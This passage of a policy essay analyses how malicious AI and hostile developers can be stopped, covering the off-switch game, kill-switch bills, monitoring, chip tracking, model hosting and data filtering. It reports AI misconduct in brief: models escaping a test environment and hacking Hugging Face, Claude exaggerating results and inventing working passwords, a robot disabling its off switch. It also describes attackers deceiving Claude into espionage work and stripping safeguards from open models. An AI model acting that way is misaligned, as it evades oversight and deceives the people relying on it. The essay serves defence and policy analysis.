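So the program waits, and it has a reason to keep the off switch working, because the manager knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, if the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might turn out either good or bad. Even if the program were 99 per cent sure that the archive was junk, waiting would be worth 9.9 and deleting at once 9.7.

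The human does have to choose fairly well. If the manager decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth half of −2, which is −1, and the program would do better to switch itself off. The paper's example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the original analysis from particular patterns of belief and human error to any pattern, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The argument for deference therefore doesn't depend on the particular patterns used in the original, but it does depend on the robot's builder wanting it to serve the person at the switch.

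A hostile developer could build the machine to attack a hospital's computers and fix the value of the attack at +10, whatever people want. The person at the switch would always refuse the attack and press the switch, so waiting is worth 0. The machine therefore attacks without waiting, because attacking is worth 10.

| Option | File program, unsure what its manager wants | Attack program, value fixed at +10 |
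|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 10 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 6 | 0 |

Both machines do the same calculation correctly, and the second has not malfunctioned. The difference comes from the builder's choices about whose benefit counts and how much doubt the machine has about that benefit. According to a corollary in the paper, a machine that is certain of its goal will defer only to a human whose decisions already agree with that goal.

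The machine's doubt alone wouldn't help the hospital either. A hostile developer may well want an off switch, for example to call off an attack that is drawing too much attention. Suppose the figures from the first example, +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, now stand for a criminal's profit instead of a company's benefit. Waiting for the criminal's decision is worth 6. Waiting for a police officer who always refuses is worth 0, the same as being off. The machine therefore defers to the criminal, as its builder intended. It learns nothing from the officer's refusal about the profit it is meant to increase. In the paper's terms, a switch that someone presses for reasons unconnected with the machine's goal is like a lightning strike, so the machine gains nothing by waiting for it.

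Deference therefore comes from a design choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies is easier to correct but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. A company with customers and a reputation may accept some of that loss in return for a machine that people can correct. A hostile developer would be accepting it to protect people it intends to harm.

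The game covers only a single decision, and the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. According to the paper, a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. Present-day language models don't explicitly calculate expected values, so the game can't predict how often a given model would resist shutdown. Most malicious systems found so far don't resist shutdown at all. For example, a program that generates abuse images on someone's home computer doesn't plan for its own survival, but it has no switch that anyone else can reach.

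### The service that runs the model

A company that hosts a model on its own computers can filter requests, keep logs, close accounts and turn the model off. It has none of these powers over private copies of a model whose weights it has published.

American legislators have concentrated on this layer. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also order a shutdown, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). DW explains that the company itself would disable or throttle the processes the system needs, rather than use a physical switch.

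According to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million of computing. A criminal who adapts a free model falls far below both figures. Even if a company covered by the bill released the free model, that company could not stop a copy running on someone else's machine.

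An insider may hide a harmful purpose in a model that passes its tests, but a company that hosts the model can still switch it off once the harm is discovered.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Monitoring works best against hostile developers who rent their models. The most detailed example is the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers built their attack software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. By the definition used here, that whole system was malicious AI, though Claude itself was not.

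Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. It had been trained against such misuse, but the attackers deceived it about the purpose of the work.

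Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September because of its persistent pattern of activity, after no single request had been enough to get the attackers stopped. At its busiest, the system sent thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second, which investigators took as proof that software, not a person, was running the operation. Anthropic did not publish a start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the campaign ran before Anthropic noticed it.

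The investigation then took ten days. Anthropic closed accounts as it found them, warned the organisations affected and passed what it learned to the authorities. Ten days is quick for an investigation of this size, but slow compared with the attack. In one example from the report, Claude took two to six hours to get into a database, copy it and sort the contents by value. A person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. At that speed, an attacker could fit about 40 thefts into ten days, even if each took the full six hours and they ran one after another. The real number was surely much lower, because Anthropic was closing accounts throughout and not every attack succeeded, but the comparison gives an idea of how much an attacker can do between detection and the last ban.

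The bans stopped the group from using the accounts Anthropic had found, but they could not undo the break-ins. Anthropic confirmed that a handful had succeeded, and the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that several came before the company disrupted the activity. There were also signs that the group had already handed its access to other teams. An account that an intruder has created inside a victim's network keeps working even after the intruder loses access to Claude. The victims had to remove such accounts themselves, though Anthropic had at least warned them to look.

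Claude's mistakes also hindered the attackers. It often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. These mistakes were a lucky obstacle rather than a safeguard, and attackers will face fewer of them as models improve.

If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, it would have had to use a weaker one, since open models then trailed by six months or more. But nobody outside the group would have seen its requests. There would have been no accounts to close and no list of 30 targets to warn. A victim that had not noticed the break-in would not have been told about it, and one that had noticed could not easily have learned that 29 other organisations were targeted too. An intelligence agency might still have been watching the group by other means, but the public would probably not know that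 an AI system had carried out most of the attack.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in its commentary *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models and that capable attackers may choose open models instead.

### How well monitoring works on rented models

One success isn't enough to show how often monitoring works, and a company can't report the campaigns it misses. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only those with enough detail to analyse. It scores each account's risk out of 100, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The paper acknowledges that better detection may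 explain part of the rise.

The espionage group scored the full 100, but using 30 distinct attack techniques, as it did, was not unusual. Although the median account used 16, dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many as the group, and several low-risk ones used more. The group stood out because its software linked the techniques into a single operation with little human help. A monitor that counted suspicious techniques could therefore have ranked the group alongside much less dangerous users. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is changing its detection to look for this kind of automation.

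Anthropic has also begun to immediately block some prohibited requests to its most capable models, such as requests to develop ransomware. This addresses the weakness that the ten-day investigation exposed, because it can stop a step in an attack before it happens. But defenders also need much of what attackers ask for. A security team, for example, may need a working exploit to check whether a repair has fixed a flaw. Anthropic therefore sends riskier requests of this kind through a programme that verifies defenders, which adds some work for honest users.

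Bans fail when they depend on knowing who the customer is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model at the account holder's expense. At least 14 of the 42 organisations on the activist's list were broken into. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks. The logs recorded all this activity, but under the name of an innocent customer.

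The methods of the 2025 espionage campaign later spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, from state services to individuals. Closing the original group's accounts could not prevent this. Anyone can now download software that does much of what the group had to build its own tools to do, and it doesn't depend on any one company's model.

Monitoring has had better results where the harm takes time to build up. Anthropic removed an account that had produced at least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites, most of which had attracted few real readers. It is hard to know how much the removal helped, because many influence operations never find an audience anyway. Another operation promoted Russian interests in the Central African Republic. Its operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the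 operator fell back on claims attributed to anonymous sources. The refusal held because the operator was renting the model and could not retrain it. Yet Anthropic first learned of this operation from an outside research project, so its own monitoring had not been enough.

### The hardware

A hostile developer who runs a private copy of a model still needs chips, and someone else almost always makes them, so hardware is the one place inside the developer's own system where another party could install a fail-safe. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong* describes an early proposal to do this. Under it, regulators could remotely check whether an AI system was legitimate and shut down its chips if it misbehaved. A chip could also disable itself if anyone tampered with it. The proposal relied on the small number of companies that make such hardware,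 and named Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

The proposal has the right structure for dealing with a hostile developer because it doesn't require the developer's consent. But it acknowledged that not every option was feasible or free of drawbacks. New rules for chips do nothing about the chips that people already own. Someone also has to know which chips to shut down, and a model that writes malware uses much the same kinds of arithmetic as one that writes accounting software. A regulator therefore needs other evidence to know when to use the switch, and a private operation produces little. Monitoring of chips and cloud services might supply some.

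Remote shutdown would also be hard to extend to smaller systems. The proposal was meant for the training of very large systems, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A developer who adapts GLM-5.2 can run it on eight, and an image generator needs only a home computer. Covering every chip that could run a harmful model would put a switch in a vast number of machines used for harmless purposes. The switch would become worth attacking, because anyone who gained control of it could turn off the computers of hospitals, banks and the defenders themselves. States that make their own chips could also leave the switch out.

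### The systems under attack

Banks, companies and government agencies control the payment systems, networks and databases that an attacker would target, and they do not want the attack to succeed. They can require a second login check, fix known flaws and delay large payments without the hostile developer's cooperation.

These measures still matter a lot. The attacks that Anthropic described in 2026 relied on methods defenders already knew, including stolen passwords, phishing and devices missing security updates. But AI made the attacks cheaper and faster. Some break-ins took two or three hours, and one person could attack dozens of victims at once, so defences that rely on someone noticing an alarm the next morning have become much weaker.

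Each organisation also has to protect itself, while the attacker can choose among them. Suppose a system attacks 30 organisations and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it out, independently of the others. The chance that it gets into at least one is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. If every organisation improves to 99 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent. But the attacking system loses nothing when it fails, and it can move on to another 30 organisations.

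An outside system can sometimes stop a malicious AI instead of only keeping it out. Lee and colleagues found that stop signals placed in web pages halt some malicious agents, but the signals work less well when the builder has prepared for them, and they also halt legitimate agents. For now, outside systems mostly keep a malicious AI out and leave it running.

### What fail-safes still achieve

Fail-safes are still useful, because most AI systems come from developers who do not want them to cause harm, and those systems can still go wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In August, Rep. Ted Lieu was quoted as saying that advanced closed models were "already doing" unauthorised hacks of other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A shutdown capability suits such cases well, because the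 company has the controls and wants to use them. The bill can be worth passing even if it does not stop hostile developers, but a public that believes it stops them may neglect the measures that would.

Fail-safes also stop attackers who lack skill. Someone who can't retrain a model or run one on a private server has to use it roughly as the developer made it. The 832 banned accounts suggest that many attackers still use monitored services. About 80 per cent of those accounts used Claude Code, presumably because it was good and easy to use. Fail-safes will stop fewer unskilled attackers if criminals begin to sell access to privately run open models, as Saxe expects.

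Fail-safes make misuse harder for skilled attackers. Anthropic reported that one Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get at an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. He was persistent enough to also attack about 30 AI companies in four days. During the period its report covers, Anthropic found no malicious use of its most capable models, Fable and the Mythos class, apart from one case of distillation, in which someone trains another model on the outputs of the first. The company can report only what it detects, but close control of the strongest models seems to have kept them away from most attackers, which is useful for the months before open models catch up.

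How much harm monitoring prevents depends on which attackers it stops. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 would-be attackers can only rent a model, and each would do one unit of harm. The other 100 can run their own, and each would do ten. If monitoring stops half of the renters and none of the rest, the number of attackers falls by 45 per cent, from 1,000 to 550, but the harm falls by only 24 per cent, from 1,900 units to 1,450. A company that judged its monitoring by the number of accounts it closed would therefore overestimate how much it protected the public. If each attacker who can run a model did 100 units of harm instead of ten, stopping the same renters would prevent only about 4 per cent of the total.

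## Can hostile developers be found before they do harm?

A hostile developer can leave out every fail-safe, but it still needs chips, computing time and, in nearly every known case, somebody else's model. Such an input is a choke point if many developers need it and only a few suppliers control it. Those suppliers can refuse to sell, ask who the buyer is or report a strange order without the hostile developer's consent.

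| Choke point | Who controls it | Whom it could expose or hinder | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A few chip companies and the governments that license exports | States and large groups that train their own models | Anyone who needs only a handful of chips |
| Cloud computing | Companies that rent out chips | Customers who place very large orders or use their real names | Owners of private hardware, users of stolen accounts |
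| Unreleased weights | The company that trained the model | Thieves and insiders | Anyone satisfied with an open-weight model |
| Hosting platforms | Sites such as Hugging Face | People who openly offer a model for attacks | People who alter a model privately |
| Training data | Whoever trains the original model | People who lack the knowledge that the developer left out | People who have that knowledge, or who train their own model |

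### Advanced chips

Since 2022 the United States has required sellers to get a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. The controls aim to slow rival states and have little to do with criminal gangs.

Smugglers have evaded chip export controls on a large scale. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. That would be enough for about 56,000 of the eight-chip servers that can run GLM-5.2. A chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of these intermediaries can divert it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that vendors openly sell restricted Nvidia chips at a market in Shenzhen.

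Nobody knows how much is smuggled. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes, and researchers estimate the rest from those. The total is twice what investigators have found if half of the trade is still hidden, and ten times as much if 90 per cent is.

American lawmakers now want to check where exported chips are. In September 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways to do this and preferred "pings", in which a trusted server sends a chip a signal and times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal can travel faster, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow connection can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer.

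The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They would still send inspectors to follow up suspicious results. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* concludes that the checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's serious shortcomings.

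The Chip Security Act would make some kind of check compulsory. In November 2026 Congress was considering including it in the annual defence bill. The industry's trade association had called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

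The draft is loose in places. Pings are only one of the permitted methods, along with inspections and companies' own statements. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the inspections need only be "periodic". Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can arrive at short notice, which leaves no time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but her point is simple and the text she quotes supports it. The same text gives the government up to a year after the law passes to impose the requirement.

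The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress's Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a different objection by comparing the checks to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a flaw that let others misuse that access. The comparison goes too far in one respect, because a ping reveals a chip's rough location and not its owner's data, but any security mechanism added to a chip can still have flaws.

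Even a perfect location check would miss most of the hostile developers known so far. The bill covers chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it would not cover a server that a criminal in Ohio bought legally. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill also cannot be read to require a kill switch to turn chips off. Location checks are mainly useful against a state, or a company working for one, that needs thousands of chips it can't lawfully buy.

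### Cloud providers

A hostile developer who can't buy AI chips can rent them. Banks must identify their customers before opening an account, and the same principle could apply to companies that rent out chips. These companies would verify each customer's identity, find out who was really paying, and report very large orders.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for foreign customers. It would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it. Without such a rule, providers largely decide for themselves how closely to check their customers.

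Customer identification works best for big training runs. Renting thousands of chips for months costs millions of dollars, and so few customers do it that a provider can ask each one what the chips are for. Adapting an existing model takes much less computing. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate that one thorough retraining run on a language model with 6.9 billion weights took about ten hours on a single H200 chip, or $50. A provider that questioned everyone who spent $50 would also have to question students, start-ups and hospitals.

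A provider also learns little about a customer's purpose from a name. It could learn more by inspecting the customer's work, but many customers rent private servers so that nobody else can read their data. And hostile developers can rent under someone else's name, as users of stolen accounts already do.

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that governments can oversee frontier AI companies because there are so few of them. But AI capabilities spread quickly to smaller actors, whose work the state can't easily see. Laws that apply only above a certain amount of computing exclude those actors by design. Identifying developers may do more good after an attack, when police can trace a payment, and the prospect of being caught deters people who fear prison.

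### Unreleased weights

A company that keeps its weights secret controls who can use its best model, as long as nobody steals them. RAND's "Securing AI Model Weights" lists 38 ways to attack a company's weights and describes five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, the middle one should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and the highest should stop the most capable states. This scale is useful because it ties each precaution to a type of hostile developer. A company at the middle level is protected against most of the people who might want its model, but not against a foreign intelligence service.

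Security can also fail from the inside. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's models hacked the company's own infrastructure before they reached Hugging Face in July. This shows that a leading company's internal defences had gaps, though not that the weights were at risk.

A rival can copy some of a model's ability through distillation, without access to its weights. In July the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot AI of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. But Uren notes that both Ball, who had by then joined OpenAI, and Nathan Lambert doubted that distillation explained how good the Chinese models had become. If they are right, stopping all distillation of American models would not prevent strong open models from appearing.

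Secrecy therefore helps only until open models catch up, and governments could delay that by restricting publication. In July, Uren expected both Washington and Beijing to limit open-weight models. China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The draft would therefore probably not end the supply of free models.

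### Hosting platforms and the case of Hugging Face

Most people who want an open-weight model get it from a hosting platform, and Hugging Face is the best known. It is an obvious place to look for malicious AI because people upload altered models there and label them themselves. In July 2026, more than 6,500 of its models had labels such as "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). That July count is roughly one in 500 of the approximately 3.27 million public model repositories the site had by November.

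Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Its rule on child abuse and terrorism material is broader because it covers what anyone could do with a model, whatever it was designed for. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a requirement that users minimise the risk that an upload "could be used" to generate such material. A model without safeguards might well break this rule without breaking the one on cyberattacks.

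In early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber operations. Other models by the same uploader stayed up, including another GLM-5.3 without safeguards, which the uploader said refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Different developers described a third version as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

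Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, defends models that have had them removed. He says the removal turns a model into "an answering machine" and nothing more. By the definition used here, he is right unless someone altered the model in order to do harm. "Offensive security" is also the usual term for professionals' work attacking a system with its owner's permission.

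Hugging Face itself needed a model that wouldn't refuse its requests when it investigated the July break-in. The safeguards on closed models blocked the analysis because the companies behind them couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, which it said took hours instead of days.

But Weidmann's defence concerns the intent of the person who alters the model, and we can learn little from it about the people who download it. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, with its restrictions removed, complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, calls these models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the result to everybody is a different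 matter. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work inside a model, would like a middle course in which people can customise models without losing every safeguard.

Other platforms have the same difficulty. GitHub, a code-sharing platform, looks at how a project is configured and marketed when it decides whether an AI tool breaks its rules on abuse material and extremism (*Synthetic Media and AI Tools*). This is sensible, but a rule based on marketing mainly catches people who are honest about what they are doing, because an uploader can respond by describing the same model more carefully.

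Platforms can automatically search model files for hidden malware. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a security researcher scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five that contained malware, which people had already downloaded 2,428 times. The scan could detect the malware because it was an ordinary program hidden in the file, but no scan of a model's weights can reveal what the person who downloads the model intends to do.

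Removal doesn't always last, either. In May 2025 the image-model site Civitai changed its rules and deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. Users uploaded copies elsewhere, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found thousands of them on Hugging Face two months later. Deletion still makes models harder to find for people who want a ready-made tool, but it doesn't affect a hostile developer who downloads an ordinary model such as GLM-5.3, alters it at home and never uploads the result.

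### Training data

The publisher of an open-weight model can also make it less useful to hostile developers by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. This doesn't help find them, but it limits what those who go undetected can do with the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They drew up a list of specialist terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to possible weapons, and software flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest version of the filter deleted every flagged document, or 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a gentler version, a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to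 the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about the removed biology. They resisted attempts to teach them the missing material for up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if the user supplies it, and that no defence they tested withstood a combination of attacks. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for behaviours such as writing abusive text. They tested fairly weak models, using multiple-choice questions on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous facts. How well filtering would work in a model as capable as GLM-5.3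 is still unknown.

They also doubt that requiring 10,000 steps would stop many attackers, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run more. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter would cost under $100. That estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable training text, which could be the main obstacle. The question set and documents that O'Brien's team used cost their makers more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material would be harder to assemble. A state could assemble it, but a lone individual probably could not.

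Three studies from 2026 take the idea further:

- *Finer filtering.* In January, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the figure was only about one-thirtieth.
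- *Protein models.* In October, Maiwald and colleagues left viral proteins out of the training data for models that analyse proteins. The models got worse at viruses and stayed about as good at everything else, and the effect grew with the size of the model. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost ability, for no more than about $80 even in the largest model.
- *Active suppression.* In November, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then used some of them to push the model the other way. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one extra step made it worse at predicting medical text. To undo this in a model with about a billion weights took 2.09 million tokens of further training, against 0.10 million after filtering alone.

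The improvement in DETER is twentyfold, up from threefold in the smallest model tested, so the method may become stronger as models grow. But two million tokens is still a tiny amount, about as much text as fifteen novels and roughly 0.01 per cent of the model's training data. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two studies used different models and tests of recovery.

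Filtering training data probably works better against biological attacks than against computer attacks. Facts about a particular virus appear in specialised papers that a developer can leave out of the data. But finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing it, and few developers would publish a model that couldn't program.

The method also carries a political risk. *Position* (2026), a paper subtitled *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, points out that a government could use the same filters to remove historical events or unwelcome opinions. Anyone who filters public datasets could influence models that other people train on them, without those people knowing. Developers who filter for safety should therefore publish what kinds of material they remove. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies that mentioned such filtering in 2025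 gave no precise details.

### How good would detection have to be?

Checks at the choke points can miss hostile developers, who can choose the route that suppliers watch least. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 hostile projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance of escaping notice. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. To bring that down to 5 per cent, the authorities would have to cut each project's chance of escape to about 0.26 per cent.

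False alarms are also a problem. In a second invented example, the same 20 hostile projects are hidden among a million, and a screening system detects 95 per cent of hostile projects but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. It would flag about 19 hostile projects and roughly 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged project in 54 would be hostile.

Investigators could examine a thousand cases if the stakes were high enough. They could also run a second, independent check on every project the first check flags. Suppose the second check recognises 95 per cent of the hostile projects and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the harmless ones.

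| Invented example | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile projects found, out of 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Harmless projects flagged | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Chance that at least one hostile project escapes | 64% | 87% |

The second check clears almost everyone who was wrongly flagged, but it also lets more hostile projects through. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one missed project could do. A system that stopped 18 out of 20 fraud gangs would be a great success, but the same system would very likely fail if any one project could kill millions of people.

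### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extends that second case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which bring both benefit and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and a great deal of industry, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home.

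His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means three things. States have a limited ability to prevent crimes before they happen, the world has a limited ability to solve problems that need all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. For a weapon that individuals could make, the argument runs as follows:

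1. Some technology may one day let a very small group cause a catastrophe.
2. Among billions of people, a few would use it, even at the cost of their own lives.
3. Ordinary policing catches most criminals after the crime, and misses some altogether.
4. A single miss would be a catastrophe, so the police would have to stop practically every attempt in advance.
5. To do that, they would have to know what practically everybody was doing.

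Bostrom illustrates the last step with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings and passes anything suspicious to a human officer. He argues that the more probable it is that the world is vulnerable in this way, the stronger the reason to have such powers, but he does not recommend building the panopticon now. He also considers alternatives, such as holding back dangerous technologies or reducing the number of people who want destruction, but doubts that either would be enough alone.

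Bengio's worry about a public recipe for superintelligence has the same form, with AI as the black ball. Today's malicious AI does serious harm but doesn't threaten civilisation, so the case for watching everybody depends on what future systems will let a few people do. Supporters and critics disagree mainly about that.

The objection from liberty is that surveillance would harm everyone immediately, whether or not a black ball ever appears. People who know that someone may be listening are less likely to organise a protest, speak frankly to a lawyer or read about a forbidden subject. There would also be many false alarms. Software that watched eight billion people and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them would put eight million innocent people under suspicion in a single round.

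Abuse may be the more serious objection, because states may themselves be hostile developers. A government that could see every private AI project could suppress its opponents' projects and protect its own. Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could help a tyranny entrench itself, but he thinks people must weigh that danger against the devastation that surveillance might prevent. This is hard because nobody has a good estimate of either probability. Courts and independent inspectors could reduce the risk of abuse in a democracy, but they would do little in a country where the government controls them.

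Even those who accept the argument would find it hard to put into practice. A hostile developer can alter a model on a private computer, so monitoring would have to reach inside homes and offices. It would also have to cover every country, and states that distrust one another are unlikely to allow that. Ball thinks absolute control over AI development is probably unachievable, and that nobody is offering it. He would settle for "a modicum of order", beginning with the few companies at the frontier.

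Ball's approach leaves small hostile developers largely unwatched, and they are the people the vulnerable world hypothesis is about. But chips and large cloud orders are easier to watch than people, and watching them invades the privacy of fewer innocent people. Missing small developers would matter most if small groups became able to cause a catastrophe faster than governments could respond. Bostrom suggests that states might prepare a surveillance system in advance and switch it on only when they need it. He concedes that such a system is dangerous even if its builders never intend to use it.

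## Which laws reach a hostile developer?

Finding a hostile developer does little good unless the authorities have a law they can use. Some laws put duties on companies that train large models, others ban particular uses of AI, and others make it a crime to build or possess a harmful tool. The duties on companies are the most debated, but they reach almost no hostile developers. Criminal law reaches many more, if the police can arrest them.

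Suppose a criminal downloads an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of text chosen to make it more useful for crime, and runs it on a private server. Laws differ widely in how they treat that criminal.

### Duties on large developers

Lawmakers wanted a simple way to identify the most powerful models, and most chose the amount of computing used in training. A common estimate is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. The criminal's fine-tuning therefore takes about 6 × 30 billion weights × 100 million tokens = 1.8 × 10^19 operations, which one eight-chip server could do in about two hours.

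The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes the model poses a "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

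The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model takes on these duties. The Commission considers a modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the computing used for the modification must be "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model". A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other.

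If the original developer trained the 30-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion to meet the one-third test. That is over 50,000 times the 100 million tokens the criminal used.

| Test | Threshold in operations | How many times too small the fine-tuning is |
|---|---|---|
| EU: modified model, original figure unknown, no systemic risk | A third of 10^23 | About 1,900 |
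| EU: general-purpose model | 10^23 | About 5,600 |
| EU: modified model, original trained on 15 trillion tokens | A third of 2.7 × 10^24 | 50,000 |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | 10^25 | About 560,000 |
| California and New York: frontier model | 10^26 | About 5.6 million |

The example is not unusually small. When O'Brien's team retrained their filtered models to restore the missing biology knowledge, the longest runs took about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, calculated with the same formula.

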